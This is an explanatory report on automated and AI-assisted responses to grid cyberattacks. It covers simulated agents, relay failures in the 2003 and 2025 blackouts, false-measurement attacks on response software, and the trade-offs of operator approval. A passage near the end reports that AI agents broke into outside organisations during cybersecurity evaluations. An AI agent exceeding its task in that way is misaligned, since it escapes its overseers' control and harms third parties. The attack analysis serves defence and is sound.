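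Under the same rule, the program that only reconnected lines after they had opened, which is called reclosing, completed fewer weeks than doing nothing, because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again. It faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for doing nothing. The numbers depend on the benchmark's rule, but a real attacker who still controls a breaker can also reopen it. A reclosing agent would need to know whether the attacker had gone, and the competition's observations don't include that.

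### Training agents to counter a cyberattack

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) describes an agent trained to stop voltage swings caused by attackers who had compromised some of the solar inverters and similar equipment on a network. The agent could change how the uncompromised inverters responded to voltage. In the simulated examples reported, this stopped the swings almost immediately, and the agent restored the original settings once the attack was over.

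The agent had to reduce solar output during a midday attack but not during a morning one. An inverter's real power P and reactive power Q must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ S², where S is its rating. An inverter rated at 10 kVA that produces 6 kW in the morning can still supply or absorb 8 kVAr of reactive power. At midday, when it produces 10 kW, it has no capacity left for reactive power and must cut its output to 8 kW to free up 6 kVAr. The agent adjusts only healthy inverters, so the method relies on someone knowing which ones are healthy.

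*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (2020) deals with attacks that disable transmission lines in several stages. Its method identifies the most damaging sequences of lines, then plans a defence against them with the resources available. This helps a utility decide what to protect in advance, but the defence may be in the wrong place if an attacker follows a different sequence.

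### Language models that operate a simulated grid

A language-model agent is a language model that can use other programs, such as a grid simulator, and act on the results. Unlike a switching agent, it can read an alarm log or an operating procedure, but it is slower and may produce false statements.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 failing cases from a 118-bus grid and 46 from an 89-bus grid. In each case, a shortage of reactive power kept the power-flow calculation from finding voltages that balanced the flows at every bus. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch reactive-power equipment on or off and change transformer settings. Those with tools had up to ten moves and 40 minutes.

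Models that could test their actions in the simulator generally succeeded more often than models that had to give the whole sequence of actions at once. Dividing the work among several agents cost more without consistently improving the results. Some attempts failed because the model chose an action that wasn't allowed or ran out of time, and DeepSeek V3.2 often didn't answer in the required format. An operator would need to catch such failures before relying on the tool in an emergency.

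The benchmark is narrower than its name suggests, because its rules prohibit switching lines, shedding load and shifting generation. It therefore doesn't test isolation, islanding or rerouting. A case can count as solved even if some voltages are still outside their normal range. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, set-up and case only once, although a language model may answer differently the next time.

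In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) test agents on a job closer to a grid engineer's. The agent looks for dangerous combinations of failures, proposes remedies and submits a report. A separate program, hidden from the agent, does its own calculations to check whether the remedies would work. Agents differed in how well they found the worst failures, whether they submitted a report, and whether they wasted simulations by repeating them.

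A language model can also help train another system. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model reviews a switching agent's past mistakes during training and suggests better actions to learn from. The agent can then act without waiting for the slow language model, but it may learn that model's errors.

### What RESILAGENT tests and what it proposes

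*RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader system. Software agents would monitor the network, the grid, cameras and the weather, a simulation would test possible responses, and a language model would write an action plan. The system would carry out low-risk steps itself, but would take high-impact actions only after they passed a check in the simulation and an operator then confirmed them.

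The paper describes two scenarios, neither of which was a test of the system. In one, intruders and saboteurs attack a national grid during a heatwave, and the system proposes shedding load, starting generators and isolating part of the communication network. In the other, malware shuts down solar inverters during a storm, and the system forms an island around a hospital and a shelter.

The tests were small and used stand-ins for several components. On a simulated 14-bus grid, combining physical measurements with an invented network signal raised the detector's AUC from 0.81 to 0.84. The simulator checked 15 single failures in about a quarter of a second and found no overloads.

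In the only test of the whole chain, a script combined live weather data, the grid check, the detector and a small Llama model. The model took 12.8 seconds to write a plan, which it labelled high-severity even though the grid check had found no danger. The script only recorded the plan, so the test can't show whether the actions would have helped. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that a decision would take about 17 seconds in practice. That could be fast enough to advise an operator about an overheating line, but probably not to respond to a change like the one in the earlier island example, where the frequency fell by 1 Hz in 1.2 seconds.

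### Advice for control rooms

In spring 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) launched a programme called EVE@PNNL to develop AI tools with utilities that would advise operators, and to test them in its simulated control room. The news site AZoM reports that such tools could help operators decide which parts of a grid to isolate, where to send electricity and which generators to use. The announcement describes a test bed and gives no results.

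PNNL has since partnered with Amazon Web Services. According to AZoM, they will test neuro-symbolic AI, which combines pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of the grid. They aim to reduce the errors that language models make, and the operator would still make the decision.

PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) illustrates how hard it may be to know when to trust such advice. It describes an algorithm, trained on data from the eastern North American grid, that was 85% reliable. The article also calls this figure the algorithm's confidence in its own decisions, which is not the same as reliability. Experts who reviewed the data could predict some of the algorithm's behaviour that was not reflected in its confidence scores.

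Companies already use learning systems for more limited tasks. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses: forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting unusual market prices. Neither use involves grid switching. ERCOT regards language models as promising support tools but warns that their reliability is limited in critical applications.

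### How far are these systems from a live grid?

| System | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues' tree search | Changes the grid's layout | Simulation |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller | Changes the layout, generation and storage | Simulation |
| Inverter agent (2020) | Changes inverter settings during an attack | Simulation |
| RestoreBench agents | Adjust voltage equipment | Simulation |
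| PowerAgentBench-SS agents | Report dangerous failures and remedies | Advice in simulated studies |
| RESILAGENT | Writes an action plan | Advice in a scripted test |
| PNNL's planned tools | Suggest what to isolate | Advice in a simulated control room |
| ERCOT's current tools | Forecast and flag unusual prices | Advice on live data |

None of these systems acts on live equipment. Moving one there would expose it to problems that the tests leave out.

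The competition simulators calculate steady power flows every five minutes. They do not model the few AC cycles in which generators can fall out of step, so they can score an action as a success when the real grid would already have broken up.

The agents also receive complete and correct measurements. In the feeder example in the section on rerouting, one false load reading made a good plan cause a larger outage. Checking an action in a simulator first doesn't solve this, because the simulator starts from the same false readings. An attacker might also craft readings to mislead a trained neural network.

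A grid model can be out of date even if no attacker has tampered with it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller kept using outage factors for the grid's original layout after the layout had changed, because of how the 2026 competition platform worked. The controller still did well, perhaps because it checked candidate actions in a simulation that used the current layout. In a real control room, the same error could affect both the outage factors and the simulation.

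Size is another obstacle. Real transmission networks have thousands of buses, while the grids in these tests had 14 to 118. A larger grid has more possible actions, and each one takes longer to simulate. A controller can keep up by considering only a small selection of actions, but it may then miss the one it needs.

Finally, the designers knew what kind of attack to expect. The competition's opponent disconnects single lines for a limited time. It doesn't falsify measurements, block the controller's commands or change its plan in response to the defence. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest testing against attackers that adapt their timing and targets to do the most damage. Such a test would also show whether learned systems cope better with unfamiliar attacks than search and optimisation do. That possible advantage is the main remaining reason to prefer a learned system.

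## What happens when an automatic action is mistaken or provoked by the attacker?

A learned controller that does well in simulation can make an outage worse on a live grid, and so can a relay that follows its settings. Relays did this in the 2003 blackout in North America and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Neither was caused by a cyberattack, but they are the best evidence of what happens when many automatic devices respond to the same disturbance.

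### North America, 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and short-circuited, and their relays correctly disconnected them. The power shifted to other lines, and just before 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, even though that line had not short-circuited.

That relay divided voltage by current to calculate impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the calculated impedance falls. Suppose a relay trips below 70 ohms. At 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, it calculates 200 ohms and does not trip. If heavy load, rather than a short circuit, raises the current to 3,000 amps and lowers the voltage to 180,000 volts, the relay calculates 60 ohms and trips.

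Engineers made such relays sensitive so that they could serve as backups, clearing a fault on a neighbouring line if that line's own relay failed. But according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, similar relays then opened overloaded lines across Ohio and Michigan, which sped up the cascade. Once Sammis-Star had opened, neither operators nor automatic equipment could have contained the cascade, which was essentially over seven minutes later. The Task Force found no evidence that an attacker had caused or contributed to it.

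### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with excessive voltage. The times and amounts in the table come from slides summarising the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
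| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are now open |

Some of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. When they disconnected to protect their own plants, the voltage rose and pushed other generators past their limits, so each disconnection made another more likely.

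The voltage limits left little room for error. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules allowed the 400,000-volt grid to reach 435,000 volts in transient conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. Some generators had relays set to trip below the required voltage, and some tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage peak pass. These relays worked as set, but their settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid.

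Automatic load shedding then started in both countries. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the load shedding worked correctly on the transmission grid, though the company has an interest in how others judge its part in the blackout. Load shedding still could not stop the collapse, because it is designed for a shortage of generation and the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which can raise the voltage further.

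One automatic action did help. Protection devices opened the alternating-current lines between France and Spain when the two sides lost synchronism, according to S&P Global. The rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of southern France.

An automated response system could start a similar chain of events. If it disconnected a group of suspicious solar farms while the voltage was high, it might remove the equipment that was holding the voltage down. The system would therefore need to check reactive power and how close the remaining generators were to their voltage limits, not just whether the grid could spare the farms' megawatts.

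### How often do relays get it wrong?

A relay misoperates when it trips unnecessarily, trips too slowly or fails to trip. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by all protection system operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. In the western grid, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC.

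The most common causes of error are incorrect settings and relay failures. Response software has more settings and inputs than a relay, so a utility has little reason to expect a lower error rate from it at first.

The 5.6% is the share of relay operations that were mistaken. It leaves out the long periods in which relays correctly do nothing, so it isn't the chance that a relay will make a mistake on a given day. The rate can also rise when the grid is doing well, because relays then operate less often. In the northeastern region, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024, while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, and the rate went from 8.3% to 12.3%. If misoperations had stayed at 145, the fall in operations alone would have raised the rate to 9.3%.

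Misoperations are common in serious events. Of the 60 transmission-related events NERC analysed in 2024, 34 involved at least one misoperation. The misoperations did not necessarily cause those events, since a disturbance makes many relays operate and any of them can misoperate. An automated response system would also be most active during a disturbance.

### How can a learned controller fail?

A learned controller can make the same mistakes as a relay with fixed settings, and it can also fail in ways that such a relay can't. Learned controllers don't yet operate switches on live grids, so concern about these failures is based on reasoning and simulations.

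RAND, a U.S. research organisation, warns in an article that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data barely covered. The Iberian blackout shows how this could happen. ENTSO-E calls it the first blackout of its kind, so a controller trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of a cascade caused by high voltage. It might have learned to shed load when frequency falls, which did not help in this case.

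A controller can also become outdated as the grid changes, which engineers call drift. According to NERC, the North American grid had 5.4 gigawatts of solar capacity available at peak demand in 2014 and 71.6 in 2024, while coal fell from 310 to 180 gigawatts. A controller trained on the 2014 grid would have learned to operate with far more rotating machines than there are now. Relay settings go out of date too, but an engineer can recalculate them. An engineer has to retest a neural network to find its errors, and the tests may not include the conditions that have changed.

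The training goal may also ignore who loses power. Suppose a controller must disconnect at least 4 MW. One feeder supplies 4 MW to a hospital and some apartments, and another supplies 5 MW to warehouses. A controller that minimises lost megawatts will disconnect the hospital every time the same problem occurs. RAND gives the example of a system that diverts energy from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's overall performance. Designers can give the hospital more weight, but somebody has to decide how much, and whether the same neighbourhood should lose power twice in a week.

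### When several controllers correct the same problem

Controllers that work well alone can disturb one another. Suppose n controllers all measure the same power imbalance, and each corrects a share g of it at the same moment without knowing about the others. If the imbalance is eₖ at step k, the next one is

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − n·g·eₖ = (1 − ng)eₖ

The imbalance shrinks only if 1 − ng is between −1 and 1, so ng must be between 0 and 2. The table shows a 100 MW imbalance when each controller corrects 60% of what it measures.

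| Controllers | At the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 40 MW | 16 MW | 6 MW |
| 2 | 100 MW | −20 MW | 4 MW | −1 MW |
| 3 | 100 MW | −80 MW | 64 MW | −51 MW |
| 4 | 100 MW | −140 MW | 196 MW | −274 MW |

Two controllers correct the imbalance better than one, but three make it swing back and forth, and four make it grow. A utility that tested three or fewer would not see this failure. Engineers avoid the problem in droop control by choosing settings that make the sources share a change in load. Learned controllers from different suppliers may not be coordinated this way.

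### RAND's simulations of a partly automated grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, simulated a grid in which some operators have AI and others don't. It adapted an existing game-theory model with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much demand to serve on behalf of groups of customers. The model calculates the grid's overall welfare as the sum of the aggregators' benefits, minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

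At each step, some randomly chosen operators lose their network connection. The model then picks one operator, who can change its plan if it is still connected. It chooses an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u(a) is the operator's payoff and T sets how strongly it favours the best option. The sum covers every action a′ that it can consider. Bad choices are unlikely but never impossible. If there are two options and T times the difference in payoff is 5, the operator picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time, or about seven times in 1,000 decisions.

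Tapia and colleagues gave AI operators one advantage at a time. The operators could consider more options, make decisions more often, lose their network connection half as often, or pick the best option more reliably. For each advantage, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI operators of each kind, and also with six of only one kind.

Only the first advantage, which let AI operators switch to any level of generation or demand while the others could only make small changes to their current plan, kept the grid from reaching its best result. The best possible welfare was close to zero.

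| AI operators | Result |
|---|---|
| One of each kind | Average final welfare of about −15,000, reached slowly |
| Three of each kind | Average final welfare of about −16,000, reached faster |
| Larger numbers of each kind | Faster improvement, but more runs drifted towards about −4.5 million |
| AI operators limited to small changes | About −970,000, with no drift to the worst result |

The paper is inconsistent on whether three or six AI operators of each kind worked best, so it doesn't give a reliable limit, but the general pattern is clearer. An operator that can change its output by only 10 MW can make a mistake of at most 10 MW, which the next operator can correct. If an AI operator wrongly changes its output by 300 MW, neighbours that move 10 MW at a time need 30 turns to offset the mistake, and another AI operator may make a large mistake in the meantime.

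However, the result is less specific to AI than the title suggests. Many runs ended in the same bad result when the researchers reproduced the original model, in which no operator had AI and all could choose from the full range of moves. The cause is therefore the combination of large moves and random mistakes. The AI operators in the failed runs had no special protection against such mistakes, and a more accurate AI system might make fewer.

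The researchers also could not fully reproduce the original study's results, and they tested only one algorithm. Their model does not include breakers, falling frequency or an attacker, so RAND's article goes too far when it describes the tests as simulations of "a working power grid". The simulations do support limiting how much one automatic decision can change.

### How can an attacker provoke the defence?

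An attacker who can't open a breaker directly may be able to make the utility's response software open it by feeding the software false measurements or alarms. The software then disconnects healthy equipment with a valid command sent by the normal route. A filter that blocks unknown senders won't stop this command, because it comes from the utility's own system.

This can also delay the diagnosis. The logs show the defence working as intended against an apparent threat, so staff may spend the first hour examining the equipment that the software disconnected while the false measurements keep arriving from somewhere else.

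Repeated false triggers can do more harm than a single one because they use up reserves. In the remedial action example from the section on protection schemes, the scheme trips a 30 MW generator and reserves replace the lost power. Suppose the grid has 80 MW of reserve and a tripped generator needs six hours to return. Two false triggers within six hours use up 60 MW, and a third, on another generator of the same size, leaves the grid 10 MW short. The full reserve could cover any one of these trips, so a rule that evaluates each trip separately would have allowed all three.

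False alarms also make operators less willing to rely on the system. After a week of needless isolations, they may raise the alarm threshold or switch off the automatic response. An attacker could provoke false alarms to weaken the defence in this way.

### A simulated attack on wide-area control

In *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage false readings could do through an automatic control system. This system uses PMU readings from distant parts of a grid to damp slow swings between groups of generators. It is neither a remedial action scheme nor a learned switching agent, so the results apply to those only by analogy.

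The simulated attacker altered readings so that the control system pushed frequency and voltage away from normal. Every change had to be small enough for the detection software to accept as ordinary variation. An optimisation program searched for the most harmful set of changes within those limits, so this is a worst case that most real attackers probably could not achieve. In the study, relays trip when frequency moves more than 0.5 Hz from normal. A relay that disconnects a generator at that point is responding to a real deviation caused by the false readings.

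The researchers measured harm as the total deviation of frequency and voltage over time. The attack raised this total to 3.3 times its level in normal operation on the 39-bus grid and 8.1 times on the 118-bus grid. An attacker who could reach the wide-area system caused a 0.5 Hz deviation more than twice as fast as one limited to the slower system that adjusts generation. The researchers checked their model's normal behaviour on a test bed with a real-time simulator.

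They then replaced the fixed detection limits with limits learned from normal operation:

| Measure | Effect of learned limits |
|---|---|
| Harm the attacker could cause | Fell by 15.5% to 55% |
| Trips by over-frequency relays | None in any configuration |
| Attacks that avoid detection | Still possible in every configuration |

Preventing the relay trips is the most valuable result, because a trip turns a disturbance into a loss of generation. Four learning methods, including a neural network, produced the limits, but the choice of method mattered less than how tight the limits were. A utility may therefore gain more from choosing carefully how much variation to accept than from buying a more sophisticated detector.

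Haider and colleagues set tight limits, chosen so that their simulated normal run would always pass. Harmless changes might exceed these limits on a day with different weather or an unusual load, a risk the study doesn't measure. The limits also widen while the grid is recovering from a disturbance. This avoids false alarms but probably gives an attacker the most room to act when the grid is weakest.

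### Why is the response system itself a target?

A program that can open breakers at 50 substations gives whoever controls it the same power. An attacker would otherwise have to gain control of the equipment at each substation or take over the control room, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015. The response system adds another way in, and the substations are configured to carry out its commands.

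An attacker may not have to take over the automated response system to make it act wrongly later. Changing its list of trusted devices, its model of the grid or the data used to retrain it could be enough. NERC warns that automated tools add "an increasing web of rules, algorithms, and interdependencies" to grid operation, and utilities have to protect and test every dependency.

A general-purpose AI agent may exceed its authority even if no attacker has changed it. In 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents show that instructions and a supposedly isolated test environment may not keep a capable agent within its task. However, they involved computer networks and do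 not show how often an agent built for grid switching would open a breaker without permission.

### What does waiting cost?

Making software wait for a person can also be dangerous, because people may act too slowly, as they did in both blackouts.

In Spain, operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that switching them by hand took too long for operators to connect the rest. Only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation in the table and the opening of the last alternating-current lines.

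Operators had disconnected some of the reactors earlier, when low voltage during swings in power and voltage required it. Their measures against the swings worked but also raised the voltage. An automatic control that reconnected the reactors as the voltage rose might have helped, but it would have had to act within seconds.

Operators in Ohio in 2003 had more time, but they didn't know they needed to act. The local utility's alarm software had failed more than an hour and a half before the cascade began, and its operators hadn't noticed. The Task Force concluded that by about 3:46 p.m. only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that even this may have been too late, but no one disconnected it. A rule that requires a person's approval works only if that person has accurate information about the grid, and an attacker may have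 blocked or falsified that information.

An attacker with access to many breakers can open them faster than even a well-informed operator could read the alarms.

Delay is especially harmful if it lets separate problems combine. In *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems*, Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026) simulated three increasingly severe attacks, inspired by the attack on Poland, on a 39-bus grid. On an index they devised, cascading and simultaneous failures did nearly eight times as much harm as isolated ones. Bad weather and economic or regulatory pressures then multiplied that harm by almost six. These figures depend on how strongly the researchers assumed each problem would aggravate the others, so they can't be converted into megawatts. Still, the results are a reason to contain the first failure before a second one occurs.

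### Comparing the two errors

WECC regards a relay's failure to trip, or a slow trip, as more severe than a needless trip, because the fault stays on the grid longer and relays farther away have to clear it. There were six such failures in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. But that ranking applies to short circuits, which are certain to do damage, whereas a suspected attacker may do nothing for months.

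The harm from mistaken action and the harm from waiting can be compared in megawatt-hours that customers don't receive. In the example from the section on detection, isolating a healthy substation deprives customers of 50 MWh, while isolating an attacked one prevents a loss of 950 MWh. Suppose there are nine false alarms a year, and an operator who reviews every alarm rejects eight of them and approves isolation in every real attack. The review delays isolation, which then prevents a loss of only 600 MWh per attack instead of 950.

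Automatic isolation loses 9 × 50 = 450 MWh a year, regardless of the number of real attacks. Waiting for approval loses 50 MWh to the remaining false alarm, plus 350 MWh for each real attack.

| Real attacks | Yearly cost of automatic isolation | Yearly cost of waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 450 MWh | 85 MWh |
| One a year | 450 MWh | 400 MWh |
| Two a year | 450 MWh | 750 MWh |
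| Nine a year | 450 MWh | 3,200 MWh |

Waiting for a review is better than automatic isolation until real attacks reach slightly more than one a year. If attacks are so fast that isolation after a review saves nothing, each one causes the full loss of 950 MWh, and automatic isolation becomes better at about one attack every two and a half years. Even that rate would be very high for most substations.

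An attacker who provokes 20 more false alarms a year adds 1,000 MWh to the supply lost through automatic isolation. If the system waits for an operator who still rejects eight in nine false alarms, the added loss is only about 110 MWh. A tired operator may reject fewer, but the attacker can no longer be sure that every false alarm will disconnect something.

The averages also do not show the possibility of a collapse. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the Iberian blackout cut off 25,638 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. If power returned at a steady rate, customers went without roughly 240,000 MWh, as much as in 4,800 needless isolations of 50 MWh each.

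If a needless isolation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a collapse of that size, the average loss it causes rises by 240 MWh, from 50 to 290 MWh. Under the threshold rule, the software should then isolate only if the probability of an attack is above 23%, instead of 5%. But leaving a real attacker connected can also cause a collapse. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, the loss that isolation prevents rises by 2,400 MWh to 3,350 MWh, and the threshold falls to about 8%.

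Nobody knows these small probabilities accurately, and they change with the condition of the grid, which a fixed threshold would not take into account. Spain's grid should normally survive the sudden loss of 355 MW. But on 28 April 2025, when the voltage was already high and little reactive power control was left, a loss of that size was the first of three that led to a collapse.

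## When must a person approve the action, and how can the machine's authority be limited?

One argument for requiring a person's approval is that an operator may know about current grid conditions that a fixed threshold can't take into account, such as a crew replacing a relay at the substation behind the alarm, or a neighbouring line being out for repair. Another is that somebody has to answer for a decision to cut off a hospital, and software can't. People may also cope better with events that nobody planned for, such as the high-voltage cascade in Spain, since they can at least notice that something doesn't fit and stop.

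The first argument for autonomy is that a failing grid or an attacker can move faster than an operator. Control room staff may also have too much to do already. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac, 2023) reports that utilities want automation partly to reduce the mental load on these staff, who have traditionally been hesitant to accept automation.

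Which argument is stronger depends on how people perform in control rooms. Few studies examine this, and those on grid operators are very small.

### How long does an operator need?

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, timed one expert participant in PNNL's replica control room. In each of seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, the loss of a line or transformer could push voltages or line flows past their limits. The participant had to find and carry out a remedy, once with recommendations from a neural network and once without.

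First attempts without the tool took about 5 to 10 minutes. With it, the participant solved one scenario immediately from memory and the others in about 2 to 15 minutes, but was slower than without it in four of the seven scenarios. With only one participant, none of these differences was statistically significant. The test's operating manual allowed 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage and 30 minutes to correct a dangerously high one, so these times would often be fast enough for an ordinary equipment failure.

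An operator who needs 5 to 10 minutes per substation would be too slow to counter an attack on many substations. Dealing with 30 in turn would take two and a half to five hours, while the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 needed about half an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because approving a prepared action should take less time than working out a remedy, and most control rooms have more than one operator.

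### How many alarms can a control room handle?

*Survey on excessive alarms power system control* (Prince, Wollenberg and Bertoignolli, 1989) reported that most respondents thought their operators had too many alarms, particularly in emergencies. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) found that the number and complexity of alarms were still rising. Svensson's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden concludes from interviews and questionnaires that a more volatile grid has shifted operators' tasks from monitoring to action.

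ABB's *Alarm Management for SCADA control rooms* gives rough targets of less than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. ABB sells control systems, but the second target roughly matches an experiment mentioned in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which found that fewer than 10 alarms in 10 minutes had no effect on operators. An attack that set off one alarm at each of 30 substations within 10 minutes would produce three times that number.

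Requests for approval add to this load. The 21,000 false alarms a year estimated earlier for a research detector would produce one request every 25 minutes. If each took five minutes to review, an operator would spend a fifth of every shift rejecting them. A utility with such a detector needs to improve it before relying on it to trigger responses, whether or not an operator must approve them.

### Do operators accept bad advice?

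People who work with automation tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in aviation and monitoring tasks in which people missed problems that the system had not flagged, or followed its advice when it was wrong. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result. Evidence on whether time pressure increases the bias is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

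In the small studies available, grid operators were more often cautious about software recommendations than blindly trusting. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested one participant, who trusted the written procedures more than the software tool in five of the seven scenarios. The tool recommended disconnecting customers too often, and each time the participant managed without doing so. If the tool had acted alone, it might have cut off customers unnecessarily.

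But in another scenario, the participant made a mistake that an automatic check could have caught. The participant found a plan that removed every violation in a trial calculation, but left out one step when carrying it out because they were confident that fewer actions would be enough, and some violations remained. This is a reason to run the same final check on a person's commands as on the software's.

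The transmission operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions in a Dutch control room. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight senior operators who use it. The tool shows several options with the evidence for and against each, which should make operators compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one. The control-room operators make every decision and carry it out themselves.

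Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. In a recorded session, three operators sometimes skipped the screen that showed exactly which switches to operate. The researchers say this was because the operators already knew the answer. That is plausible, but overreliance would look the same, and the test never included poor advice that could have shown whether operators were relying too much on the tool.

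### Do operators lose the skill to take over?

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) ranks overreliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of automation in control rooms. Operators know their part of the grid in detail, and persuasive recommendations could gradually erode that knowledge. The paper therefore recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in chemical plants, where people who have only been watching for a long time suddenly become essential when the automation fails.

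Researchers disagree about how large this problem is. The "lumberjack effect" is the claim that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators in a full control room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not properly test the claim.

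The Ukrainian companies could restore power by hand because their crews still knew how. A utility that automates routine switching can keep that ability by having operators do the switching themselves on some shifts and by sending crews to practise at substations.

### When does approval add nothing?

Requiring an operator's approval does not make a decision more reliable if the operator sees the same false readings as the software. Suppose an attacker makes a healthy line appear overloaded. The software recommends opening the line, and the operator sees the overload on the screen and agrees.

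Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested how one crew of two licensed operators responded to false readings in a nuclear plant simulator. The crew faced two accident scenarios with correct readings and four in which some instruments falsely showed normal conditions. The reactor core had enough cooling in all six scenarios. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit and once joked that it might be a cyberattack, but they mostly followed their procedures and said that diagnosis normally comes after the plant is stable. Automatic safety systems also activated.

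The result is only suggestive because it comes from one crew in an unusual set-up. It is encouraging for procedures that work whatever the cause, but less so for human approval of a cyber response, which requires the diagnosis that these operators postponed. An operator can make that diagnosis only with evidence from outside the suspect system, such as a phone call to someone at the substation or a reading from a meter with its own communication link.

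Approval also adds no protection when the operator has no time to think. In the earlier island example, the frequency fell by 1 Hz in 1.2 seconds, which is too fast for a person to assess an action before approving it. The operator may then take the blame for a decision that the software effectively made.

Software can also do work that people don't have time for. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission operator, describes an AI tool that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand and buys the reserve energy to correct them. When the tool only gave advice, operators hardly used it, partly because it took so long to use, and Swissgrid brought in interns to operate it. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an "autopilot" that activates reserves by itself, while operators regularly check the results.

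This is a real case of AI acting on a live grid with a human on the loop. However, the AI balances energy and doesn't open or close breakers, and a later purchase can usually offset a poor one. The account comes from the company itself and gives no error rate.

### What happens if nobody answers?

A person can approve an action in advance, approve it when the software proposes it, or have a chance to veto it. The most important difference between these arrangements is what happens when the operator doesn't respond.

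| Form of approval | When the person decides | If nobody responds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | Hours to years before, by approving a rule or plan | The action goes ahead | The event may differ from the one in the plan |
| For each action | After the software proposes it | Nothing happens | An attacker can delay the defence by keeping operators busy |
| Veto | During a countdown | The action goes ahead | A busy operator lets mistakes through |

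For example, the previous section's figures were nine false alarms a year, 50 MWh lost in each needless isolation and 950 MWh saved by isolating a substation under attack. Suppose operators are too busy to answer three requests in ten but decide the rest correctly and quickly. If the software needs approval, unanswered requests lead to an average loss of 0.3 × 950 = 285 MWh for each real attack. If it acts unless an operator vetoes it, unanswered false alarms lead to an average loss of 0.3 × 9 × 50 = 135 MWh a year.

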